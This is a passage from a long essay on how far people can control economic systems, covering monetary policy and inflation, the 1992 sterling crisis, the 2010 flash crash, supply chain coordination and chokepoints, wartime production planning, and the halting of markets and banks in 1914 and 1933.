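The averages don't show that the Fed eased policy after a severe downturn in the spring of 1980. The federal funds rate dropped from over 17 percent in April to about 9 percent in July. Officials then tightened again, and the rate passed 19 percent in 1981. Romer and Romer count two separate tightenings, in October 1979 and May 1981. Unemployment reached 10.8 percent at the end of 1982, at that time the highest since the Great Depression.

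Two tightenings of average effect would account for about 3 points of the fall in inflation, which was more than 10 points in the table. But the official figures exaggerate the fall. The consumer price index of the time included mortgage interest, so the Fed's rate rises pushed measured inflation up and its later cuts pulled it down. In 2022, the economists Marijn Bolhuis, Judd Cramer and Lawrence Summers recalculated the index with modern methods and found that core inflation, which leaves out food and energy, fell by about 5 points in this period, compared with 11 in the official statistics.

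Three of the five points of disinflation would make policy the main cause. Its share could be larger, since the federal funds rate rose 7.5 points around the 1979 tightening, more than twice the average, although Romer and Romer think the size of a rate rise is a poor guide to the severity of a tightening. Cheaper oil after 1981 also helped lower inflation. But the bias-corrected estimates imply that even a 7.5-point rise would lower the price level by less than 2 percent, leaving most of the disinflation unexplained. It seems more likely that those estimates miss the effect of a central bank persuading people that it will accept a deep recession. Policy probably caused most of the fall in inflation, but it also caused job losses that few governments would choose to repeat.

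Models predicted the effects of the next big tightening less well. The Fed raised rates by more than 5 percentage points between March 2022 and July 2023, and Romer and Romer expected "substantial negative impacts on real GDP and inflation in 2023 and 2024". Inflation fell from about 7 percent to under 3 percent by the end of 2023. But output grew by nearly 3 percent in both 2023 and 2024, and unemployment was only 4.1 percent at the end of 2024. Inflation also fell sooner after the rate increases than the usual delays would suggest, probably in part because pandemic shortages were easing. The Fed got much of what it wanted, but some of that would have happened without the rate increases.

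### How close inflation is to its target now

Inflation has since moved away from the target again. American inflation, measured by the Fed's preferred price index for personal consumption expenditures, was 2.9 percent in December 2025, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *December 2025 Personal Income and Outlays Historical Comparisons* (2026). Marketplace's *Rising inflation strengthens case for Fed rate hikes* (2026) reported that it was 3.8 percent by October 2026, or 3.3 percent without food and energy. In August, the Fed's chairman, Kevin Warsh, spoke of "65 months of elevated inflation", as quoted in Pringle's *Kevin Warsh finally threw Wall Street some crumbs on what he's thinking* (2026).

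Euro area inflation was 2.1 percent in October 2025, almost exactly on target. Eurostat's *Annual inflation up to 4.0% in the euro area* (2026) reports that it had risen to 4.0 percent a year later, with energy contributing 1.89 percentage points. It eased to an estimated 3.7 percent in November, according to Xinhua's *Eurozone inflation falls to 3.7 pct in November* (2026). British inflation was 3.5 percent in September. The Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) announces a rise in the Bank's main rate to 4 percent and forecasts inflation of around 5 percent by the middle of 2027.

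War in the Middle East has driven up energy prices, and central banks have no tool to fix the cause. Ross Mayfield, an investment strategist, told Marketplace that Fed officials know "they can't pump more oil or help ships get through the Strait of Hormuz". They can only reduce demand, so that other prices rise more slowly. In the euro area, inflation excluding energy was 2.3 percent in October, slightly lower than a year before. This is some evidence that the central bank still controls the part of inflation it can influence.

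The American record is harder to excuse, because inflation was above target long before this energy shock. The public may also have stopped expecting 2 percent. *Fed governor admits people now think higher inflation is the new normal* (Ma, 2026) reports that the Fed governor Christopher Waller said people now treat higher inflation as normal and the Fed might need to shock them out of it. Xinhua's *U.S. core PCE inflation hits 3-year high in October* (2026) reported that Waller had signalled support for a half-point rate rise, twice the increase that markets expected in December. The Fed has to manage people's expectations to control inflation, a problem that grid operators don't have with generators.

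### Three limits on a lever

The Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen showed in 1952 that a government generally needs at least as many independent levers as it has targets. Suppose inflation is 4 percent and unemployment 5 percent, and the government wants 2 and 4. Suppose also that each point on the interest rate, r, lowers inflation by half a point and raises unemployment by half a point:

inflation = 4 − 0.5r

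unemployment = 5 + 0.5r

Raising the interest rate by 4 points brings inflation to 2 percent but unemployment to 7. Cutting it by 2 points brings unemployment to 4 percent but inflation to 5. Public spending would be a second lever, but if it affects the economy only by raising total demand, it has the same effect as a rate cut. Inflation and unemployment will still add up to 9, while the targets of 2 percent inflation and 4 percent unemployment add up to 6. The government needs a lever that works differently, such as a training scheme that lowers unemployment without raising prices. It could then raise the interest rate by 4 points and use the scheme to bring unemployment from 7 percent to 4. The Fed must by law pursue both stable prices and maximum employment, so when an oil shock raises both inflation and unemployment, it has to choose which goal to miss.

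Goodhart's law, which the British economist Charles Goodhart stated in 1975, is that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once officials try to use it for control. Unlike a generator, a bank may change how it works when officials begin to rely on its behaviour. At the time, many economists believed that controlling the quantity of money would control inflation. The Bank of England had a scheme, nicknamed the corset, that penalised banks whose deposits grew too fast, and banks responded by arranging loans in ways that the official measure of money missed. When the authorities abolished the corset in 1980, this lending returned to the banks' books. The money supply grew far faster than the government's target range of 7 to 11 percent, yet inflation fell from 18 percent in 1980 to under 5 percent in 1983, so the quantity of money was no longer a useful guide to inflation.

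A country also faces a trilemma, because it can't have a fixed exchange rate, free movement of capital and an independent monetary policy all at once. If investors can move money freely and trust the exchange rate to stay fixed, they will put it wherever interest rates are higher. If a country then sets its rate well below that of the country whose currency it is pegged to, investors will move money out until the country raises its rate or abandons the peg. The United States lets the dollar float. Denmark, which ties its currency to the euro, largely follows the European Central Bank's interest rates. China has relied on restricting the movement of capital.

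### Sterling on 16 September 1992

Britain joined the European exchange rate mechanism in October 1990 and promised to keep the pound within 6 percent of 2.95 German marks, which meant a floor of about 2.78. Germany's central bank then kept interest rates high to restrain the inflation that followed reunification. Britain was in recession, with unemployment at about 10 percent, and needed lower rates. It couldn't cut them much without breaking its promise, and investors began to bet that it would break the promise.

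On the morning of 16 September 1992, the Bank of England was buying huge quantities of pounds to hold up their price. At 11:00 the government raised the base rate from 10 to 12 percent, and at 14:15 it announced a further rise to 15 percent for the next day. The pound stayed at its floor in the European Exchange Rate Mechanism, and that evening the chancellor, Norman Lamont, suspended Britain's membership. The 15 percent rate never took effect. The pound fell by more than 10 percent against the mark within weeks, and the Treasury later estimated the cost of the defence at £3.3 billion.

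The British government could still raise interest rates throughout the day. Sweden's central bank raised its overnight lending rate to 500 percent on the same date and kept its own peg for another two months. Britain had formal control, the power to intervene regardless of the harm, but no longer had usable control, the power to intervene without doing more harm than the country would accept. Most British homeowners had variable-rate mortgages, so a long period at 15 percent would soon have raised their payments. Investors could work this out, and every rate rise in a recession made Britain's promise to hold its peg look harder to keep.

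Once Britain stopped defending its exchange rate, it could use interest rates to control inflation instead. In October 1992 the government adopted an inflation target, initially a range of 1 to 4 percent, and by January 1993 the base rate was down to 6 percent. In 1997 the government gave the Bank of England the power to set interest rates, and for nearly ten years after that, inflation stayed within one percentage point of its target. This was partly due to benign conditions, since inflation was low in most rich countries. Even so, Britain gained better control of inflation in the years after it lost control of the exchange rate in a day, and anyone who counted only the loss would badly misjudge the result.

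### The flash crash and the circuit breakers

In 1992, ministers had a few hours to respond to currency traders. On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulate the markets involved, reconstructed the event in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

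At 14:32 a large investor started a computer program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed trading firms bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster. In one 14-second period these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. As in Spain's blackout, each automatic response triggered the next. The futures price fell by more than 5 percent in under five minutes.

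At 14:45:28 an automatic rule at the exchange paused trading in the futures for five seconds. Buyers returned and the price began to recover. The panic had already spread to individual shares, and more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60 percent above or below the shares' recent values, some as low as a penny and others as high as $100,000. The exchanges cancelled those trades afterwards.

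No official could have made a useful decision in that time, and a rule written beforehand stopped the fall. The report explaining the crash came out nearly five months later. In 2015, American prosecutors accused a London trader, Navinder Sarao, of contributing to the crash by placing orders he meant to cancel. The report had not mentioned those orders. Sarao pleaded guilty the following year, but it is still uncertain how much his orders mattered.

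The market-wide circuit breakers, rules that stop trading after a large fall, had not stopped trading because their lowest threshold was a 10 percent fall. Regulators first added pauses for single shares and then, in 2013, lowered the market-wide thresholds. A fall of 7 or 13 percent in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close now stops all US share trading for 15 minutes, unless it happens late in the day. A 20 percent fall stops trading until the next day.

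The 7 percent rule halted trading four times in March 2020, on the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th, as the pandemic spread. Trading resumed in an orderly way each time, but the halts didn't stop prices from falling. On 16 March the index closed 12 percent down. It reached its lowest point on 23 March, the day the Fed promised to buy government bonds without a fixed limit. Circuit breakers give people time to think and find buyers, but they don't control what people decide.

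A badly set threshold can worsen a sell-off. In January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker that paused trading when prices moved 5 percent and stopped it for the day at 7 percent. Investors rushed to sell before trading stopped, the market closed early on two of the first four days, and the regulator dropped the rule. Authorities have also closed markets and banks for much longer, as the United States did in 1914 and 1933, but those closures were much more disruptive.

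### What regulators could not see in 2008

The crisis of 2008 began more slowly, but regulators could see little of it. Many of the dangerous exposures were in credit default swaps, contracts whose seller promises to cover the buyer's loss if a borrower fails to pay. Firms arranged these contracts privately, and Congress had exempted most of them from oversight in 2000. By the end of 2007, the insurer AIG had sold swaps covering more than $500 billion of debt. On 16 September 2008, a day after the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, the Fed agreed to lend AIG $85 billion to prevent its collapse.

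Market participants knew little about how much the sellers of credit default swaps on Lehman's debt would owe when it failed, and estimates ran as high as $400 billion. When the sellers settled most of the contracts in October, net payments came to $5.2 billion, because many firms had bought and sold similar amounts of protection and their debts largely cancelled out. In the weeks before the settlement, banks had become reluctant to lend to one another because they couldn't tell which of their rivals faced ruin.

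The Fed also ran out of room to cut interest rates. In December 2008 it lowered its target rate to between 0 and 0.25 percent, and it could go little lower because people can always hold cash instead. It turned to buying bonds on a vast scale, which had less certain effects than cutting rates.

Missing data was only part of the problem. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded in 2011 that the crisis was avoidable, and that the Fed had the power to set sounder mortgage standards but hadn't used it. By contrast, regulators had very little control over credit default swaps to begin with. Governments agreed in 2009 that firms should report such contracts to central databases, but gaps in the reporting took years to close. When the investment firm Archegos failed in 2021, its banks lost more than $10 billion, in part because none of them could see how much it had borrowed from the others.

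### Do markets control governments?

Some observers conclude from episodes like the one in 1992 that markets control governments. More recently, in September 2022, the British government announced a budget with about £45 billion of unfunded tax cuts. Investors sold government bonds, 30-year borrowing costs rose by more than a percentage point within days, and the prime minister, Liz Truss, resigned within a month. In April 2025, after a sharp sell-off in US government bonds, Donald Trump suspended many of the tariffs he had announced a week earlier.

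Others, such as the economic historian Karl Polanyi in *The Great Transformation* (1944), argue that states deliberately created free markets through law and administration. Governments issue money, enforce contracts and decide which banks to rescue. They can also overpower investors. In July 2012, when Spain was paying more than 7 percent to borrow for ten years, the president of the European Central Bank, Mario Draghi, promised to do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro. Spain's borrowing costs fell by about 2 percentage points by the end of the year, although the central bank never bought any bonds under the programme it announced to back the promise.

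The British crisis of 2022 supports both sides. Bond sales forced the government to reverse its budget, but the Bank of England stopped the sales by offering to buy bonds. A government that borrows in its own currency and has its central bank's support can withstand a lot of selling, though the result may be higher inflation. A government that has promised a fixed exchange rate, or borrows in a currency it can't create, can withstand much less.

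If control means setting goals and reliably reaching them, investors don't control governments, even when they force them to abandon a policy. The people who sold British bonds were mostly trying to avoid losses, and some pension funds had to sell to raise cash. They had no common plan for tax policy. Their sales raised the government's borrowing costs until it gave up one goal, but left ministers to choose another.

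## Order with nobody in charge: supply chains

Nobody runs the supply chains that bring food, medicines and machine parts to a modern country, yet they deliver most of what people want on most days. Grid operators and central banks work to targets that someone chose, but roughly enough tins of tomatoes reach Leeds each week without anyone choosing how many should.

Economists call this coordination. It happens without a controller when many people adjust their plans to one another's until the plans more or less fit, without any of them aiming at the overall result. Mueller calls this second-order control, but it is not control in the strict sense, because each supermarket controls only its own shelves and nobody controls what is on shelves across the country.

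### Hayek's argument and the planners' reply

Hayek gave the best-known explanation of how this works in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He argued that much of the knowledge an economy runs on never reaches any central office. Experts can gather scientific knowledge, but not what a shipper knows about a half-empty steamer or a foreman about an idle machine, because such facts change daily and statisticians lose them when they add unlike things together. The people who have this knowledge must therefore make the decisions, and they can learn what they need to know about the rest of the economy from prices.

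Suppose a tin mine closes, or someone finds a new use for tin. The price of tin rises, and its users use less or switch to substitutes. The substitutes then become more expensive, so their users adjust too. Hardly anyone needs to know why tin became scarcer. Hayek thought the problem was how to use more knowledge than any one mind could hold, and therefore "how to dispense with the need of conscious control". He conceded that the adjustments are never perfect and work less well when prices are slow to change.

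Oskar Lange, a Polish economist who supported central planning, replied in the 1930s that socialist officials could copy the market by trial and error, raising the price of goods in shortage and lowering the price of goods in surplus. Nearly thirty years later, in *The Computer and the Market*, he argued that a computer could solve the equations for all the prices in less than a second, while the market would take far longer and might overshoot or never settle.

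This answers an earlier objection, that planners could not solve thousands of equations, better than it answers Hayek's 1945 argument. A fast computer still needs the right numbers, and Hayek argued that nobody has them all. Lange also admitted that some economic processes might be too complex for any computer. Cottrell and Cockshott (1997) later renewed the case for planning by computer, with an algorithm for short- and medium-term plans. Companies now record stocks and sales automatically, which weakens Hayek's argument somewhat, but these records don't show what a buyer would accept instead if the usual product ran out.

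Lange's argument about long-term investment was stronger. Prices reflect current conditions, which a large investment changes. For example, there was no demand for television sets before there was a television industry. Prices may therefore work well for deciding how to use existing factories but poorly for predicting which factories a country will need in twenty years.

### What full shelves prove

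A food minister who wanted full shelves would get them on most days without doing anything, so full shelves are not evidence that the minister has control. To test for control, we would have to see what happens when the minister wants something different, such as halving the country's reliance on one foreign supplier of antibiotics within five years.

Full shelves show that thousands of firms have enough control over their own small parts of the system, and that others usually step in when one fails to deliver. This isn't evidence that the system can cope with a disturbance unlike past ones. A society can depend on a system it doesn't control without trouble until the coordination fails or people want the system to do something else.

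### How far companies can see

Control starts with knowing what is happening, and most companies know little about suppliers beyond the firms they buy from directly. McKinsey's *Supply chain risk pulse 2025* (2025) surveyed 100 companies and found that 95 percent knew about risks at their direct (tier-one) suppliers, but only 42 percent knew about risks at tier two (their suppliers' suppliers) or beyond. About 58 percent had mapped their tier-two suppliers, but fewer than half of those companies had regular contact with them. Direct suppliers are often reluctant to put their customers in touch with tier-two suppliers.

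The share of companies aware of risks beyond their direct suppliers fell in 2023 and 2024, as memories of the pandemic faded. It has since risen but remains below its 2022 level, according to McKinsey's *Decoding disruption to reshape manufacturing footprints*. The companies assessed themselves, so the true shares may be lower.

In 2024 the US government surveyed companies that put older types of computer chip into their products, and asked whether any of the chips came from Chinese-owned foundries, which are factories that make chips to other firms' designs. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Report on the Use of Mature-Node Semiconductors* gives answers from 97 companies with combined annual revenue of nearly $3 trillion. Some 44 percent could not tell, 38 percent said that at least some of their products contained such chips, and 17 percent could say that none did. The average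 car in the survey contained more than 1,700 chips. Chips usually have no visible mark identifying the factory that made them, and many suppliers treat that information as confidential.

By Hayek's standard, this ignorance is fine. A company buying a chip needs to know what it costs and whether it works, but doesn't need to know which factory made it. The ignorance becomes a problem when someone adopts a goal that prices don't reflect. From December 2027, American law bars federal agencies from buying products that contain chips from certain Chinese firms. But companies could name the foundry for only 23 percent of the defence-related products they knew or expected to contain Chinese-made chips. Congress has formal control over what the government buys, but the government's suppliers don't yet know enough about where their chips come from to carry out the rule reliably.

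### The chip shortage and the blocked canal

When the lockdowns of 2020 cut car sales, carmakers cancelled orders for chips, and chipmakers sold the capacity to manufacturers of computers and phones. Car sales recovered within months, but carmakers then had to wait behind those manufacturers for chips. In February 2021 Winter Storm Uri led to power cuts in Texas and shut chip factories in Austin, and the following month a fire damaged an important plant in Japan. In September 2021 the consultancy AlixPartners estimated that the chip shortage would reduce that year's car production by 7.7 million vehicles.

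The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information* (2022) reports that, among buyers who responded, the median stock of the chips they found hardest to get fell from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than 5 days' in 2021. A foreign chip factory that closed for two or three weeks could therefore stop an American assembly line. Many of the scarce chips were cheap, old designs used in cars and medical devices.

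Producers responded to the shortage by running their factories at over 90 percent of capacity from the second quarter of 2020 through 2021. An industry forecast put their investment in 2021 at close to $150 billion, compared with a previous record of no more than $115 billion. But the main bottleneck was the capacity to make the silicon wafers from which chips are cut, and new factories take years to build, so price signals could not quickly end the shortage.

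Producers also didn't always have a clear sense of demand, the department found. Part of the reason is that a manufacturer sees its customers' orders, not final sales. Suppose a shop sells 100 radios a week and keeps two weeks' sales in stock. If sales rise to 110, it wants 220 radios in stock instead of 200. It orders 110 to replace those it sold and 20 to build up its stock, or 130 in all. Its supplier, following the same rule, now has sales of 130, wants a stock of 260 and orders 190 from the factory. Sales have risen by 10 percent, but the factory's orders have risen by 90 percent. If shop sales then stay at 110 and all deliveries arrive within the week, the supplier's next order is only 70. The factory gets a badly distorted picture of demand even though each firm has followed a sensible rule.

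Officials could do little about the chip shortage in the short run. The US Commerce Department judged that private companies were best placed to deal with the immediate problem. It set up an early warning system for factory closures and brought buyers and producers together. In September 2021, more than a year into the shortage, it asked them where the bottlenecks were. Congress approved more than $50 billion for American chipmaking and research in July 2022, when many kinds of chip were already becoming easier to find. That money could redirect the industry over the following decade, but it could not end the shortage.

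The Suez Canal blockage was much simpler, and everyone could see the cause. On 23 March 2021 the *Ever Given*, a container ship 400 metres long, ran aground and closed a route that carries about 12 percent of world trade. Some shipping companies sent vessels round Africa without waiting for instructions, but changes in freight prices could not free the ship. The canal authority and a salvage company freed it after six days with dredgers, tugs and a high tide, and the queue of about 400 ships cleared by 3 April. The blockage was costly but brief, and a factory with two weeks' stock of imported parts could survive it even if its managers had never planned for the canal to close.

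### Time to recover and time to survive

Stocks can make up for some of what a company can't see. Simchi-Levi, Schmidt and colleagues (2015), in *Identifying Risks and Mitigating Disruptions in the Automotive Supply Chain*, turned this idea into a method during three years of work with Ford. Ford bought from about 4,400 tier-one factories and had up to ten tiers of suppliers between itself and its raw materials. In 2011, floods in Thailand hit a second-tier supplier, and Ford had to stop worldwide production of one of its most profitable lines. Managers estimated that a conventional risk analysis of the tier-one sites alone would take two or three years and be obsolete by the time it was done.

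The researchers asked what Ford would lose if a given site stopped for any reason, so they didn't have to predict floods, fires or strikes. They used two measures. Time to recover is how long a site takes to return to full operation after a disruption. Time to survive is the longest the rest of the system can keep running without any loss while that site is down.

Suppose a fire closes the only factory that makes a certain sensor. The factory needs eight weeks to recover, and the carmaker's stocks will last three. The time to survive is three weeks, so the assembly plant loses five weeks of output. In a simplified form of the researchers' model, the loss is

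L = d × t − s − y

where d is demand per week, t is the time to recover, s is the stock and y is what other suppliers can make in the meantime. If we measure everything in weeks of normal output, L = 1 × 8 − 3 − 0 = 5. At 2,000 cars a week, the carmaker loses 10,000 cars. If a second supplier could provide 40 percent of the sensors from the start, y would be 0.4 × 8 = 3.2, and the loss would fall to 1.8 weeks. The time to survive would rise to five weeks, because the stock would have to cover only 60 percent of demand. When the formula gives a negative number, there is no loss.

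Suppliers tend to be optimistic about how fast they can recover. If the sensor factory had promised to recover in two weeks, the carmaker would have thought its three weeks of stock was enough. Time to survive doesn't depend on the supplier's promise, so Ford could calculate it first and then question the suppliers for which that time was short.

One analysis of 4,534 Ford supplier sites estimated that a disruption would have caused no loss of sales at 2,773 of them and a very large loss at 408. The size of the loss had little to do with how much Ford spent at a site. One serious exposure was a cheap sensor that buyers had given little attention. Some of the researchers worked for Ford, and the results are mostly estimates of hypothetical losses, but they make a good case that a company can protect itself without knowing everything about its suppliers.

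The method works because the remedies for a stopped factory are much the same whatever stopped it. A company can use its stocks, buy elsewhere or change what it builds. A few distinct responses can therefore handle hundreds of disturbances, so the company needs much less variety, in Ashby's sense, than if each disturbance required its own response. But the method protects one company at a time. Simchi-Levi and colleagues note that when a supplier fails several customers at once, they may all turn to the same backup, which then can't serve them all.

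### Steering production in wartime

A government can steer a supply chain, as the United States did on an enormous scale in the Second World War. In January 1942, weeks after the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, the government ordered carmakers to stop producing civilian cars, and the last ones left the assembly lines in February. American factories built about 3.8 million cars in 1941 but only 139 in 1943. The industry made tanks, military trucks and aircraft engines instead. The ban was fairly easy to enforce because a handful of companies made nearly all the cars, in factories that were hard to hide.

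Dividing scarce materials among thousands of war contracts was much harder. Officials first gave each contract a priority rating, and manufacturers had to fill A-1 orders before A-2 orders. But each official had reason to rate his own contracts A-1, and contractors passed the rating on to their subcontractors, until an A-1 rating meant very little. Officials then created higher ratings, which lost their meaning in the same way.

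Ratings also could not increase the supply of steel. In January 1942 the services' programmes for the year totalled about $60 billion, but planners thought only $40 billion was feasible. *Full Tide of War*, part of an official history of the war administration, reports that scores and perhaps hundreds of production lines stopped for short periods that summer and autumn because materials had run out. Some shipyards held steel they could not use for 18 months while the navy urgently needed escort ships.

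The War Production Board, which oversaw the industrial effort, next tried to decide how much of a long list of materials each plant could buy. It didn't have enough staff to do this. In November 1942 it announced the Controlled Materials Plan, which covered only steel, copper and aluminium. Landon-Lane and Rockoff (1996), in *The Paradox of Planning*, describe how it worked:

1. Each "claimant agency", such as the War Department or the Maritime Commission, estimated how much of each metal its programmes needed.
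2. The Board compared the total with the expected supply and gave each agency an allotment.
3. The agencies cut their programmes to fit and divided their allotments among their main contractors.
4. The contractors passed allotment numbers, which served as ration tickets, to their subcontractors along with their orders.
5. The mills filled the orders that carried these numbers and reported their shipments to the Board.

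Cheating could bring a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. The number of claimant agencies had grown from seven to fourteen by August 1943, according to the U.S. Naval Institute (1943). In the fourth quarter of 1943 the agencies asked for 19.6 million short tons of carbon steel, 27.5 percent more than the expected supply, and the Board allotted 16.9 million. An agency that couldn't get steel for a ship had no reason to order the engines, so rationing three metals also restrained demand for many goods the Board did not ration.

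Munitions output rose from $31.6 billion in 1942 to $56.4 billion in 1943 at constant prices, and many historians have credited the plan. Landon-Lane and Rockoff doubt this because monthly output had already reached 86 percent of its wartime peak by July 1943, when the plan became compulsory. Agencies and contractors also left some of their metal allotments unused, which would be odd if the metals were still very scarce. They think production was slow at first mainly because factories take time to build, and that markets did much of the coordinating. They compare the mobilisation to the gold rush of 1849.

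Their evidence casts more doubt on the role of the plan than on the government's ability to steer production. The growth of most kinds of munitions output sped up in January 1942, immediately after the country entered the war. Companies rushed in because the government was placing vast orders, so the resulting output was not inevitable. The government had less control over the amount. The Army's supply programme for 1942 started the year at $62 billion, and officials met their target only after cutting it to $31 billion, close to what industry actually produced. The cut may have helped, since impossible targets had been putting production out of balance.

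This history partly supports both Hayek and the planners. The government could decide that the economy would make bombers instead of cars, but its attempts to settle the details plant by plant failed. The plan that worked fairly well left most of the details to agencies and contractors.

During the mobilisation, total factor productivity in US manufacturing, the output from a given amount of labour and capital, fell by 3.7 percent a year between 1941 and 1944, or about a tenth in total, as Field (2023) estimates in *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*. The main cause, as Field explains in *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War*, was the sudden and radical change in what factories had to make, so even a perfectly run mobilisation would have lowered productivity somewhat. Households also went without new cars, and the government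 rationed petrol, shoes and meat. The government could use this much control because Americans accepted such sacrifices during a war. A government that tried the same thing to end a shortage of car chips would probably have lost the next election.

### Control through chokepoints

A state can also gain control over other countries' supply chains without managing their factories. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained how in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). Global networks tend to grow around a few hubs that carry most of the traffic. A government with legal authority over a hub can watch the traffic (the "panopticon effect") or cut off its opponents (the "chokepoint effect"). In 2012, for example, European Union sanctions required SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks, to disconnect many Iranian banks.

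China refines more than 90 percent of the world's rare earths, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Manufacturers use these 17 metals in magnets, lasers and electronics. In April 2025, during a trade dispute with the United States, China began requiring export licences for seven of them, including dysprosium and terbium, which keep the magnets in electric motors working at high temperatures. It issued licences slowly, and in May a shortage of magnets forced Ford to close a plant in Chicago for a week.

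In October 2025 China announced controls on five more rare earths and on foreign products made with Chinese material. The next month, after a summit between Xi Jinping and Donald Trump, it suspended them for a year. On 9 November 2026 it extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The April 2025 licensing rules remain in force. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) reports that China has also extended until 27 January a pause in its curbs on sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. It also reports that China still bans exports of dual-use goods to American military users.

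Licensing gives Chinese officials information as well as a way to stop exports. Applicants must say who will use the material and for what, and in 2025 Western companies complained that officials were asking for sensitive details about products and customers. The Chinese government may therefore know more than Western governments do about who uses dysprosium in some Western industries.

The buyers didn't plan this dependence. Chinese governments backed the industry for decades, and foreign manufacturers each bought from the cheapest supplier, as the price system encouraged them to. The price of a magnet didn't include the risk that one government would someday restrict the supply. Coordination that nobody directs can in this way give a single state a good deal of control.

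This power is mostly the power to stop production. Chinese officials can shut down a foreign assembly line by withholding a magnet it needs, but they can't make it produce anything. Using the power also gives customers a reason to find other suppliers. After China restricted rare-earth exports during a dispute with Japan in 2010, Japan helped finance an Australian producer, and over roughly the next decade it cut China's share of its rare-earth imports from about 90 percent to about 60 percent.

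## Halting a system and starting it again

China can stop other countries' factories by withholding rare earths. A society may also need to halt all or part of one of its own systems, because it is doing harm or because people need time to understand what has gone wrong. People often assume they will still be able to do this when every other kind of control has failed.

### Formal control and usable control

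On 16 September 1992, the British government could still raise interest rates, but the country would not have accepted the consequences. The government had formal control of rates but had lost usable control. In the same way, a society can have a switch that halts a system but be unable to use it because the consequences would be unacceptable.

Four measures help to show how much usable control people have over a halt:

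1. Time to halt: how long the system takes to stop after someone gives the order.
2. Share halted: how much of the system's activity really stops.
3. Endurance: how long the halt can last before its cost becomes unacceptable.
4. Time to restart: how long the system takes to return to normal.

Suppose a town finds poison in its water supply. Engineers can close the main valve in an hour, but flushing the pipes takes two days and refilling them takes another, so residents have to manage for three days. They have stored enough water for two. If tankers can supply 60 percent of what they need, the stored water has to cover only the other 40 percent, and it lasts 2/0.4 = 5 days. In general, stocks that would last s days on their own will last

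T = s / (1 − a)

days if substitutes meet a share a of the need. This is the time to survive that Simchi-Levi and colleagues calculated for Ford, applied to a deliberate stop. The town has formal control with or without the tankers, because the valve works. It has usable control only if T is at least three days.

### The New York Stock Exchange, 1914

In late July 1914, as Europe went to war, stock exchanges closed from Montreal to St Petersburg. The London exchange closed on the morning of 31 July, leaving New York as the only major market where frightened investors could still sell. The United States owed Europe a great deal of money, and Europeans who sold American shares could take the proceeds home in gold.

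Noble (1915), then the exchange's president, describes that morning in *The New York Stock Exchange in the Crisis of 1914*. The governing committee met at 9:45, fifteen minutes before trading was due to open, and by 9:56 it had voted to close the exchange until further notice. Noble insists that the committee acted without outside pressure. The economist William Silber (2003) doubts this in *What Happened to Liquidity When World War I Shut the NYSE?*, pointing to a message that the Treasury secretary, William McAdoo, sent through the banker J. P. Morgan Jr. at 9:30, suggesting that the exchange close.

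The trading floor reopened for bonds on 28 November, for some stocks on 12 December and for all stocks on 15 December. Even then, the exchange banned sales below certain minimum prices until April 1915. Noble writes that before the war, anyone on Wall Street who had predicted a closure of four and a half months "would have been laughed to scorn".

Some trading continued despite the halt. By the second week of August, a rival market had formed on New Street, behind the exchange building, where about 35 brokers eventually traded shares for cash. They handled between 8,000 and 12,000 shares on an average day that autumn, and about 40,000 a day at the peak in October. The same stocks had averaged about 250,000 shares a day on the exchange in the month before it closed, so New Street carried 3 to 5 percent of the old volume on average and 16 percent at its peak.

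The exchange tried to limit this outside trading. It barred its members from settling New Street trades and persuaded the leading newspapers not to print the prices, so investors looked them up in the *Morning Telegraph*, a paper about theatre and horse racing. The exchange also offered a legal alternative, in which clerks matched buyers with sellers at or above the closing prices of 30 July. When prices on New Street fell well below that level, trading in the legal market almost stopped.

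Silber found that New Street worked fairly well, with a gap between buying and selling prices only somewhat wider than on the exchange. Bender and Schneider have since published more of its prices in *More News from New Street*. Silber argues that the leak helped keep the exchange closed, because people who urgently needed cash could sell their shares elsewhere and had less reason to demand that it reopen. Noble partly agreed, calling the street trading a "safety valve" as long as it stayed small and out of the newspapers. A leak means that less of a system is halted, but it can let people keep the rest halted for longer.

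The government used that time to remove the reason for the closure. According to NYU Stern, McAdoo set up a bureau to insure ships' cargoes against war damage, hoping that rising exports would bring gold into the country. Exports did rise, and by December European selling was no longer a serious threat. Many brokers' clerks lost their jobs in the meantime. More than 1,700 people applied to a committee that helped them find work, and by May 1915 it had placed about 700 in permanent jobs.

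The closure may not have been necessary. A smaller New York exchange opened as usual at 9:30 on 31 July and traded six stocks before it too closed at 10:00. Three traded above the previous day's close and three below, and only one fell by more than 2 percent. We can't infer from six stocks what would have happened on the main exchange, but their prices showed no sign of the collapse that Noble expected.

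### The bank holiday of March 1933

Closing banks is more disruptive than closing a stock exchange, because people need banks to pay wages and buy food. In February 1933, after three years of bank failures, the governor of Michigan closed the state's banks to save a large one in Detroit. Depositors elsewhere concluded that their own banks were unsafe and rushed to withdraw cash. Currency in circulation rose from $5.47 billion on 8 February to $7.25 billion on 8 March. As with China's circuit breaker in 2016, people hurried to get their money out because they feared they would soon be unable to.

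By 4 March every state had closed its banks or restricted withdrawals, according to *Why Did FDR's Bank Holiday Succeed?* (Silber, 2009). The federal government had done nothing to stop the panic. The outgoing president, Herbert Hoover, refused to act unless his successor, Franklin Roosevelt, publicly endorsed it, and Roosevelt replied that he had no authority yet (Financial History, 2023).

Roosevelt took office on 4 March. The next day, a Sunday, he suspended all banking in the country from Monday morning. This was the first complete stoppage of the American payments system. Congress approved the order afterwards, in the Emergency Banking Act of 9 March. Roosevelt had announced a four-day closure but extended it by three days.

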